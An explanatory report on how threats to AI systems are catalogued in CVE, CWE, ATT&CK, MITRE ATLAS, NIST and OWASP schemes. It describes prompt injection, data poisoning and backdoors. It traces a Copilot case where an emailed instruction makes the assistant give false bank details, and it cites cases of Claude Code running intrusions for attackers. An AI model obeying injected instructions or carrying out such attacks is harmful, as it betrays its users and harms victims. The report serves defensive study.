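# Threat categories for AI systems and their links to components and vulnerabilities

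## What does it mean to categorise threats to an AI system?

A threat taxonomy names the ways someone might attack a system and sorts them into groups. Security teams have long used taxonomies for ordinary software, alongside public lists of known flaws, so that people in different organisations can tell whether they are dealing with the same problem. AI systems need a taxonomy that covers two kinds of attack. Attackers can exploit the same programming mistakes that occur in web servers and databases. They can also corrupt, copy or mislead a trained model, whose behaviour comes from data, without finding a programming error. The taxonomy also has to work for systems whose parts mostly come from outside the organisation that runs them.

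A company might put a support assistant on its website. The assistant uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has released for anyone to download. The company stores the model as a large file. An inference server loads that file, runs the model and returns its text. An orchestration library assembles each prompt, controls when the assistant looks something up and passes results back to the model. A search index over company documents lets the assistant quote the returns policy or a product manual. The assistant also has tools for sending email and for opening and editing support tickets. The company wrote very little of this code and did none of the model's training.

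### The basic terms, on one flaw

The standard definitions come from the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016), which Johnson, Badger and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access to information or denial of service. The person or group behind a threat is the threat actor. An asset is anything of value that the defender wants to protect. Assets overlap with components, which are the parts that make up the system. The model file is both an asset and a component, while customers' email addresses are an asset but not a component of the assistant.

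A real case makes the remaining terms easier to tell apart. Suppose the assistant's orchestration library reaches the model through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program call many different language models in one format. Before it serves a request, the gateway checks the caller's key, a secret string that works like a password, against a database. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, LiteLLM versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7 put the caller's key directly into the text of the database query. A caller could therefore send a fragment of SQL, the usual language for database queries, in place of a key, and the database would treat it as part of the command. An attacker could read the gateway's stored data, and perhaps change it, without logging in.

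The vulnerability is this flaw in these versions of LiteLLM. The weakness is the general mistake behind it, which MITRE's *CWE-89* describes as building an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could alter the command. Programmers have made that mistake in many products that have nothing to do with AI. The asset is the credentials in the gateway's database, and the threat is that an outsider reads them.

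A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. Here the tactic would be initial access, which means getting a first foothold. The technique would be using a bug or misconfiguration in an internet-facing system to get in, which MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) covers. Johnson and colleagues place procedures below techniques, where a procedure is a very detailed account of how a particular actor carries out a technique.

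NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Threat Intelligence* defines threat intelligence as threat information that somebody has analysed, interpreted or enriched enough to support decisions. For the LiteLLM flaw, the intelligence came from the security firm Sysdig. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory on April 20, 2026, GitHub's advisory database indexed it on April 24, and Sysdig saw the first attacks 36 hours after the indexing. The attackers targeted three database tables holding keys, provider credentials and configuration settings, and they already knew how LiteLLM names its tables. This is good evidence that competent attackers tried to exploit the flaw, but the evidence of damage is weak because Sysdig saw no later use of any stolen keys and stressed that it had not confirmed a compromise.

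NVD published its record of the flaw on May 8, and on the same day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A defender who waited for either would have started responding nearly two weeks after the first attacks.

### Four catalogues

Security teams look these things up in four public catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains three of them and acts as secretariat for the CVE Program, which runs the fourth.

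CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. "The LiteLLM bug" would be ambiguous, because Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes a second flaw in the same gateway, which attackers have also exploited and which involves operating-system commands rather than database queries. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from deciding a case solely on the type of technology, and mention AI by name, so flaws in an AI gateway get identifiers on the same terms as flaws in other software.

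CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the recurring types of mistake that make vulnerabilities possible. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces it to a precursor that grouped more than 1,500 CVE records under about 290 types in an attempt to find patterns in individual cases. CVE helps developers repair one instance of a mistake, while CWE helps them stop making it.

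CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) describes how attackers exploit known weaknesses in applications. The entry for the LiteLLM case would be MITRE's *CAPEC-66*, in which an attacker crafts input so that the resulting SQL statement does something the application's developers did not intend. ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge) describes what attackers do throughout an operation, both before and after they get in. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* recommends CAPEC for training developers and working out how an application could be attacked, and ATT&CK for defending networks and hunting intruders. MITRE cross-references the two where it sees a match, but analysts still have to judge some links themselves. For example, MITRE does not list the LiteLLM attacks among its examples of exploiting a public-facing application, although they fit the description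 well.

### Confusing the attack with the flaw

People use "SQL injection" to name both the mistake in CWE-89 and the attack in CAPEC-66. MITRE notes that the phrase is "attack-oriented". Using one name for both does little harm with SQL, because database programmers know how to fix the mistake, but it causes more trouble in AI security.

A traditional way to analyse an attack is to identify the asset worth protecting, the vulnerability that exposes it, and the threat that someone may exploit that vulnerability. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) applies this triad to AI. The assets it lists include training data, model parameters and the interfaces that programs use to call a model. The vulnerabilities it lists include poisoning, evasion and the insertion of backdoors, but these are things an attacker does. If someone plants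 a false document in the assistant's search index, the poisoning is the attack, and the vulnerability may be that every employee can add documents without review. The company can't patch poisoning itself, but it can change who has permission to upload. According to MITRE, descriptions of software flaws before CWE often named the method of attack or its consequence but left out the condition that made it possible, and much writing on AI threats still does the same.

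### The main types of attack, and where they land

Five names come up constantly.

Data poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Krawczyk and colleagues mention stickers on road signs, which can mislead the image classifier in a self-driving car. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by altering the finished model, so backdoors and data poisoning overlap. Model theft means copying a model, either by taking the file or by querying the model often enough to build an imitation.

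Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model treats text supplied to it as instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or the result of a tool. As in SQL injection, outside input works as a command, but the repairs differ. LiteLLM's maintainers fixed an SQL injection flaw by passing the caller's key to the database as a separate value, which the database never reads as a command. A language model reads its instructions and its material as one stream of text, and developers have only partial substitutes for that separation, such as training the model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The danger grows once the model can act. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that the institute's researchers have demonstrated the risk of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker takes over an AI system that uses tools.

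For the support assistant, a first list of assets and attacks might look like this.

| Component | Assets at stake | One plausible attack | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Reliable answers; the machine that loads the file | Someone uploads an altered copy of a popular model, and the company downloads it | Backdoor, or malicious code in the file |
| Inference server | Computing power; customers' conversations | An outsider exploits an unpatched flaw and runs other programs on the server | Ordinary software attack |
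| Orchestration library, with LiteLLM | Keys and other credentials | An outsider sends SQL in place of a key | Ordinary software attack |
| Search index | Accurate answers; confidential documents | Someone adds a false refund policy | Data poisoning |
| Email tool | Customers' correspondence; the company's reputation | An incoming message carries instructions to forward other people's mail | Indirect prompt injection |
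| Ticket tool | Customer records; the order in which staff handle cases | A customer finds odd wording that makes the model rate any ticket as urgent | Adversarial example |

Two of the six attacks would work in much the same way on systems without AI. The malicious model file is also partly a conventional software attack, because some model formats can run code on the machine that opens them. Krawczyk and colleagues list such files that the security firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Model theft is missing from the table because anyone can already download this model. Theft would become a serious concern if the company trained its copy further on private records.

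### Attacks on AI and attacks carried out with AI

The phrase "AI threat" can mean either an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out with one. In the second case, the victim may not own any AI. Krawczyk and colleagues write about defending AI systems, but they begin their section on AI threats with automated phishing and deepfakes, which are attacks carried out with AI.

The technique alone does not distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. Among its examples of exploiting a public-facing application, MITRE lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exploit a flaw in a server at the federal tax authority. The same list includes ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed servers running Ray, a framework that many companies use to train and run AI models. The attackers exploited a flaw in those servers to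 steal computing power and expose sensitive data. The Mexican attacker used AI against an ordinary server, whereas ShadowRay targeted infrastructure that AI systems depend on, and MITRE's entry does not mention the attackers using AI. A defender therefore needs to ask what the attacker was after and what they used to get it. Sometimes AI is both the target and the tool, as when an outsider hijacks the support assistant and makes it send convincing phishing mail to customers.

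### Three questions for the defender

A taxonomy is useful when it helps someone dealing with a problem work out what is happening, which component is exposed, and which known flaw allows it. Knowing what is happening can help the team anticipate what the attacker will try next. Once they know the component, they know where to look and whom to call, and identifying the flaw may lead them straight to a patch.

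In the LiteLLM case, the threat is easy to link to a component and a vulnerability. The threat is exploitation of an internet-facing application, the component is the LiteLLM gateway in any version from 1.81.16 until the fix, and the vulnerability is CVE-2026-42208. The company still has to know that it runs LiteLLM, and which version. The people who operate the assistant may never have heard of the gateway, because it came in with the orchestration library. An AIBOM, a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's components, is meant to provide this information.

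The analyst can classify the email with hidden instructions as indirect prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI, describes such techniques. The exposed component is harder to identify. The message arrived as ordinary mail, the orchestration library put it into the prompt, the model followed it, and the email tool worked as designed. There may also be no known flaw on record. The fault could lie in the company's own prompt template, or in its decision to let the assistant forward mail without asking anyone, and the CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. CWE, which has begun to add entries for AI, could at least provide a name for the type of mistake.

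A model file that an attacker built from scratch to do harm may have no CVE entry. The CVE Program's rules do not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though they can allow an identifier when someone has tampered with a legitimate product. A company that checks its downloads only against CVE could therefore miss the malicious file.

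## How do catalogues of attacker behaviour describe attacks on AI?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, arranged in the same way as ATT&CK. It gives security teams shared names for attacks, including those that may have no CVE entry, such as a hidden instruction in a customer's email. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. Before that, anyone comparing attacks on machine learning had to gather them from academic papers, vendors' blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary.

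### The matrix

Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, with the techniques that serve it listed underneath. The data file for version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen refer to a tactic in ATT&CK, such as initial access, credential access or exfiltration (getting data out), and the other two have no ATT&CK counterpart.

One of these is AI model access. An attacker who wants to mislead a model needs some way to reach it. MITRE counts many kinds of access, from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where the system collects its data. Using a product that contains a model also counts, so every customer who chats with the support assistant already has model access, although comparable access to an ordinary server would barely be the start of an attack.

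The other is AI attack staging, which covers preparing an attack for a particular model. The attacker might poison the target model, craft misleading inputs or train a substitute model to practise on. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to stop. The support assistant runs an open-weight model, so an attacker could download the same model and try thousands of messages on it before sending any to the company.

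The tactics that ATLAS and ATT&CK share don't always mean the same thing in both. Persistence in ATLAS includes leaving poisoned training data or altered models behind, so an attacker can keep a foothold without keeping a login. MITRE describes the goal of defense evasion in ATLAS as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is much narrower than hiding from defenders in general. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how ATT&CK v19 split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment, while ATLAS 2026.07 still has a single defense evasion tactic.

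### What a technique entry contains

Every technique has an identifier, a name, a description and the dates on which MITRE created and last changed it. The entry also refers to a matching ATT&CK technique where MITRE sees one. A platforms field shows whether the technique concerns predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or the wider enterprise.

The technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), for example, covers attackers who collect models, datasets, configuration files or software that a victim uses or might use. MITRE lists all three kinds of AI as its platforms. It has separate sub-techniques for datasets and models, and the attacker who downloads the support assistant's model would be using the one for models. MITRE notes that victims who host such files on their own servers may learn who has downloaded them, but the company in the example would not, because its model is on a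 public site.

The last important field is maturity, which grades the evidence behind a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels in September 2025. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research or an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or another realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to test its defences.) MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, but rates the sub-technique of acquiring datasets as only demonstrated. It rates reading a victim's journal papers as feasible.

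This is a lower bar than MITRE (2023) suggested in a fact sheet, which described ATLAS as based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The "feasible" level admits techniques with neither behind them. Including them seems reasonable for a young field, because defenders want to hear about an attack before anyone suffers it, but it means that a technique's presence in ATLAS is not evidence that anyone has used it. Even "realized" requires only one real incident, so a company can't tell from the level whether an attack happens every week or happened once in 2021.

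Each case study breaks an incident or exercise into steps and assigns the steps to tactics and techniques. According to MITRE (2021), the technique pages then show those steps as examples. One incident, mentioned in the 2023 fact sheet, was an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million. Mitigations are measures that could stop a technique from working, and MITRE's definition includes both general security concepts and classes of technology. For the support assistant, one mitigation would be to have a member of staff approve every email before the assistant forwards it.

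### Growth, and the turn to agents

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since autumn 2025. The first two rows below come from MITRE's release notes, and the figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. A data file from MITRE (2026) for version 2026.05 contains 101 techniques. The training company EC-Council counts 170, which probably includes sub-techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Mitigations |
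|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | – |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | 32 |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 | 35 |

Versions 2026.05 and 2026.07 give the same date of last change, May 27, 2026, so the count of techniques probably holds for both.

Much of the new material came through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research body that companies fund and take part in. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the phase that ended in April 2026 with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and over 10 mitigations. Sixteen organisations contributed, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The growth therefore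 reflects, at least in part, how many people were looking and what they were looking for, and does not show that attacks have increased.

In the autumn of 2025, ATLAS added its first fourteen techniques and sub-techniques focused on agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions through tools. The security firm Zenity worked with MITRE on them. An attacker using these techniques might plant false material in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, change the agent's configuration or search it for credentials, or find out which tools the agent has and use one to send data out. At about the same time, ATLAS also added lateral movement, the tactic of going from one system to others nearby. In describing it, MITRE warns that agents often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

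All of this applies to the support assistant. An attacker who learns what its tools can do has a much better idea of what to ask for.

### One case, tactic by tactic

Zenity Labs, the firm's research arm, contributed an ATLAS case study called "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. In an exercise in which nobody lost money, the researchers showed that an outsider with no account at the company could make Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier.

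In general terms, the attack passes through the ATLAS tactics as follows.

During *reconnaissance* the attacker learns how Copilot finds its material. Copilot draws on received mail, so an outsider can make text available to it by sending a message. *AI model access* is easy because Copilot is a commercial product and the attacker can practise on their own copy. During *resource development* the attacker writes the message. It has to resemble the answer to a question an employee is likely to ask about paying the supplier, so that Copilot will retrieve it, and it has to contain instructions for the model.

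*Initial access* happens when the message arrives, without anyone having to break in or click on anything. The message also gives the attacker *persistence*, since it stays among the material that Copilot searches until somebody removes it. *Execution* may come much later, when an employee asks for the supplier's bank details. Copilot then retrieves the message along with genuine documents, and the model follows the instructions in it. MITRE defines execution in terms of code under the attacker's control, and here the "code" is a few sentences of ordinary language.

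The attack also involves a kind of *defense evasion*, although the defense it has to get past is the employee. The false answer looks like any other answer from Copilot, and the attacker's instructions can affect which source it cites. The *impact* would be a payment to the wrong account.

### What the defender learns, and what is missing

A defender can use the sequence to find several places to stop the attack. The company could keep mail from strangers out of the material the assistant searches, or label it clearly as coming from outside. Staff could confirm new bank details by telephone, which would stop the fraud even if every technical measure failed. A team that looked only at the prompt injection step might focus entirely on the model and overlook the telephone check.

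Common names also let a team apply what was learned from an attack on one system to another. The support assistant, like Copilot, answers from a search index, so a false refund policy could reach a customer by nearly the same route. The team can look up the technique, read the other cases in which it appears and test its defences against it. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI has prepared scenarios for such tests, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers.

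The mapping doesn't identify the flawed component. The case study's title gives the product, Copilot, but the fault could lie in at least four parts of it. The search index accepts text from anyone who can send an email. The software that assembles the prompt puts that text next to the user's question. The model follows instructions it finds there, and the interface presents the result with a citation that makes it look reliable. The tactics and techniques would be the same whichever part someone chose to repair, but the repair would be very different, and so would the person who has to make it. A customer can change how its staff approve payments but can't retrain Microsoft's model.

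A technique's entry has fields for platform and maturity, and in some cases a matching ATT&CK technique, but none for a component, a weakness in CWE or a vulnerability in CVE. The closest the platform field comes to naming a component is "Generative AI". Leaving out these details makes sense for a catalogue of behaviour, because one technique can work against hundreds of products and a list of them would go out of date every week. However, it means that someone has to link the techniques to components and vulnerabilities elsewhere.

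*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out four aims for MITRE's Secure AI programme, including producing reproducible vulnerability reports with the AI working groups at CWE and CVE. The results that Cunningham and Dotter list a year later include new techniques, a faster way to report incidents and an interactive graph of the knowledge base, but not the vulnerability reports. The project seems to have made much more progress in describing attacks than in linking them to vulnerabilities.

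### ATT&CK moves into the same territory

ATT&CK described intrusions into ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS borrowed its structure to describe attacks on AI. This division was fairly clear for several years, but it is changing. One ATT&CK technique that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces already covers attackers who query public AI services. ATT&CK v20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026, went further in covering AI.

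MITRE's October release notes, *Updates* (2026), describe the new AI material in ATT&CK as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", which appears to mean attacks on AI and attacks carried out with it. A Japanese trade-news article, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents among the additions. The release also added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as a campaign, ATT&CK's term for a set of related intrusions over a period of time.

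Prompt injection therefore has an entry in both ATLAS (AML.T0051) and ATT&CK. A security team that finds hidden instructions in a customer's email can file the incident under either identifier or both, and a colleague who searches for only one may miss incidents filed under the other. The ATLAS field that points to ATT&CK could solve much of this problem if MITRE fills it in. ATLAS version 2026.07 can't point to ATT&CK's new entries because it came out before they did.

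A good argument for accepting the duplication is that many of the people who monitor company networks would never have seen prompt injection if it had stayed only in ATLAS. These people usually work with ATT&CK already, and their software labels alerts with its identifiers. Version 20 of ATT&CK also includes 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks, which describe how to spot techniques in logs and other records.

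ATLAS still covers attacker behaviour that would be hard to fit into a general catalogue of intrusions. Training a substitute model to practise on leaves no trace in anyone's network logs, and an attacker may poison a dataset on a public website months before the victim downloads it. A company like the one in the example probably needs ATT&CK for the gateway, the server and the stolen credentials, and ATLAS for the model and the data it learns from or retrieves. The email tool falls under both. Whether the two catalogues stay consistent will depend on how well MITRE coordinates its teams, and the defense evasion split shows that they can be inconsistent for months.

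### Testing ATT&CK on 832 banned accounts

An Anthropic study of attacks carried out *with* AI provides the best evidence of how well these categories capture what attackers do once AI is involved. It can't show how often attackers target AI systems, but it is a demanding test of the vocabulary that ATLAS inherited.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK v18, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered all fourteen tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

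Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Older formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

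Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation. Of these users, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7 per cent used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. They had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users as well. Some of that gap may come from how the score works, since a user already moving around inside a network will score higher on impact.

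The share of accounts with a medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their sample is also limited to people who used Anthropic's models, left a detailed trail and were caught by Anthropic. It therefore excludes a careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private machine.

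In this group, the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor sign of skill and danger, although analysts often treat it as a good one. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply techniques that its user would never have mastered alone.

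In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to standard tools for testing a network's defences and let it run large parts of the attack, with people stepping in at only a few key moments. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but its ATT&CK profile of 30 techniques across 13 tactics was much like that of many medium-risk users, and several low-risk users had more than 30 techniques. ATT&CK could describe each step Claude took, but it had no identifier for an AI system choosing the steps, linking them together and changing course without waiting for a person.

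Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK needs new categories that cut across the existing tactics and cover this sort of orchestration. Their evidence for the gap is weaker than the size of the study suggests. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK because the method was to look for ATT&CK techniques in the summaries, so a behaviour with no ATT&CK identifier could not have been recorded. The case for new categories therefore rests mainly on GTG-1002 and on the researchers' reading of their most dangerous cases.

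A catalogue of behaviour has reason to record whether a person or a program is making the decisions, because this can affect how fast an attack moves. For any single step, such as the use of a stolen password, the defender's logs will look much the same in either case. But a team that expects an intruder to pause for hours between steps will plan its response badly if the intruder never pauses, and a list of techniques doesn't show which to expect.

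The same gap matters when the AI system is the target. If an outsider hijacks the support assistant with one email, the assistant may then look up the customer records, select the ones that fit the instruction and send them out. An analyst can label each of those actions with a technique, but the labels alone would not show that the outsider only sent the email and the company's own software chose the later steps.

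Anthropic was in talks with MITRE about these changes in June 2026. Four months later, MITRE released ATT&CK v20, which includes AI-enabled techniques and the Mexican breach. This version still has the fifteen tactics that the April split produced, so MITRE has not made orchestration a separate tactic.

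## How do attack taxonomies and risk lists divide the same threats?

ATLAS and ATT&CK sort attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage of an operation. Other organisations sort the same attacks differently because they write for different readers. NIST groups them mainly by which property of the system the attacker violates. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation) ranks risks for developers deciding what to fix first. Some academics have sorted threats by the stage of a system's life or by the kind of loss the threats cause. An analyst who looks up one incident in all of these schemes may find categories that don't match, or sometimes no category at all.

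### NIST: what the attacker violates

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge of the model. The system is either predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Their intended readers are people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

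For example, someone who plants a false refund policy in the support assistant's search index is attacking a generative system after deployment to make it give wrong answers. The attacker needs control of one document and hardly any knowledge of the model.

The taxonomy also has a numbered index of attacks, and most of its main headings name attackers' goals. Availability violations make a system unusable or too slow. Integrity violations make it produce wrong results, and privacy compromises extract information about its training data, its users or the model itself. Misuse violations, which appear only under generative AI, get around restrictions the system's owner has set. Another heading, supply chain attacks, names a route into the system, which an attacker could use for any of the four goals.

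In slides about this edition, Vassilev gave several reasons for adding the index: it lets people refer to a particular attack or mitigation, helps companies build products that check compliance, and could later support an interface for other programs to use the taxonomy.

Those uses require each number to identify one thing, and many of these numbers don't. Prompt injection has the number NISTAML.018, which appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because a hostile prompt can serve any of those goals. Citing the number alone therefore identifies the method but not the goal. Model poisoning has three numbers: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain attacks. A search for one will miss incidents filed under the other two. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on one of the index's two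 pages, so a company that builds software on these numbers should check for corrections.

The full classification handles overlap much better than the index does, because it has five separate properties and a hostile prompt can be classified by each one. The index keeps only the type of system and, in most cases, the goal.

### The 2026 draft: agents and "SI"

NIST released the draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on November 9, 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and three others, 2026) keeps the same basic arrangement of learning methods, life-cycle stages and attacker properties. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them.

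The 2025 edition needed this because its section on the security of agents took up less than a page and its index had no heading for agents. The closest entry was "compromising connected resources", which Vassilev and colleagues placed under privacy. That category fits an email that makes the support assistant leak customer records through its tools, but it fits poorly when the email makes the assistant close every open ticket, since no private information has to leave the company.

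The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", which NIST expands as "Super Intelligence". The subject appears to be the same, since the abstract nearly repeats the 2025 one with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems", and the keywords still include artificial intelligence. But a reader could easily mistake the draft for a report on future machines, because people who write about AI usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans. NIST has made the change outside this draft too, and a topic page that dates from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*.

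NIST's new term, "SI system", makes the taxonomy harder to use as a common language, its stated purpose. A security team that searches its policies for "AI system" will miss the new term, and a team that finds it may conclude that the document doesn't apply to a support assistant. Readers can send NIST comments on the draft until December 18, 2026.

### OWASP: what to fix first

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that uses a large language model (LLM). The list is for developers, software architects, security teams and heads of security (OWASP, 2026). It is short enough for a busy team to read, and the team can use the order of the entries to decide where to start. The 2026 edition, the third, came out in early August.

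Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new ranking and each entry's previous position. The last column of the table below classifies each entry by what its name describes.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A consequence |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A design mistake |
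| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A route into the system |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A missing control |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A consequence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A consequence |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in one component |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A programming mistake |

Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Unbounded consumption means that nothing limits how much computing an outsider can use at the application operator's expense. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that many search indexes use to find passages with similar meanings. Hidden context exposure replaces "system prompt leakage" and covers anything in the model's input that the user isn't supposed to see, including retrieved text and descriptions of the model's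 tools.

OWASP also widened several entries that kept their names. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as injected text that stays in a model's memory. Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking, but it now covers chat windows that automatically fetch an image or page mentioned in the model's answer. An attacker can use these requests to send data out.

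Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, or 86 per cent. Invicti reports that the vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Excessive agency gained importance in both the practitioner vote and the incident data, so its rise to third place is the best-supported change on the list. The results for prompt injection differed sharply. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

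That may be true, but OWASP can't confirm it from the count without also knowing how many attempts the defences stopped. Prompt injection would stay in first place whatever the count if a high count is taken as evidence that the risk is serious and a low count as evidence that people are working hard to contain it.

Prompt injection may also look rare for two simpler reasons. First, vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published products. If a customer's message tricks the support assistant, the company will probably change its prompt template and tell nobody. Second, the number depends on how OWASP classifies an incident that fits several entries. An injected instruction that leaks customer records could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or both, and prompt injection would seem less common than it is if OWASP filed such cases by their consequence.

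OWASP handled misinformation differently. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but the incidents put it near the top, and it rose two places. OWASP reasons that a wrong answer now does more damage because software often acts on it. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent flaw as critical, which leads an engineer to spend three hours looking for it. OWASP therefore used the incident record to correct the vote on misinformation but explained it away for prompt injection. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but they rest on judgement, so readers shouldn't take the ranking as a measure of how often each problem occurs.

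OWASP first published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says this list covers AI systems that plan and use tools. OWASP puts a risk on the LLM list when the model is a component inside an application, and on the agent list when the model acts, using tools and memory that persists between sessions. The support assistant often does both in one conversation, serving as a component when it quotes the returns policy and as an actor when it sends an email. The company therefore needs both lists, and OWASP advises that neither is enough alone.

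### Academic proposals: stage, impact and money

Pispa and colleagues propose sorting problems by where they arise in the life cycle, which attribute of trustworthiness they affect, and how severe their impact is on a seven-level scale. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, similarly keeps effects and life-cycle stages in separate views. Recording each property separately avoids much of the overlap in NIST's index. Impact works poorly as a permanent category, though, because the same flaw can do different amounts of harm in different systems. A false passage in a search index might lead to a few refunds at a shop or a patient's death at a hospital, so someone has to judge the level again for every system.

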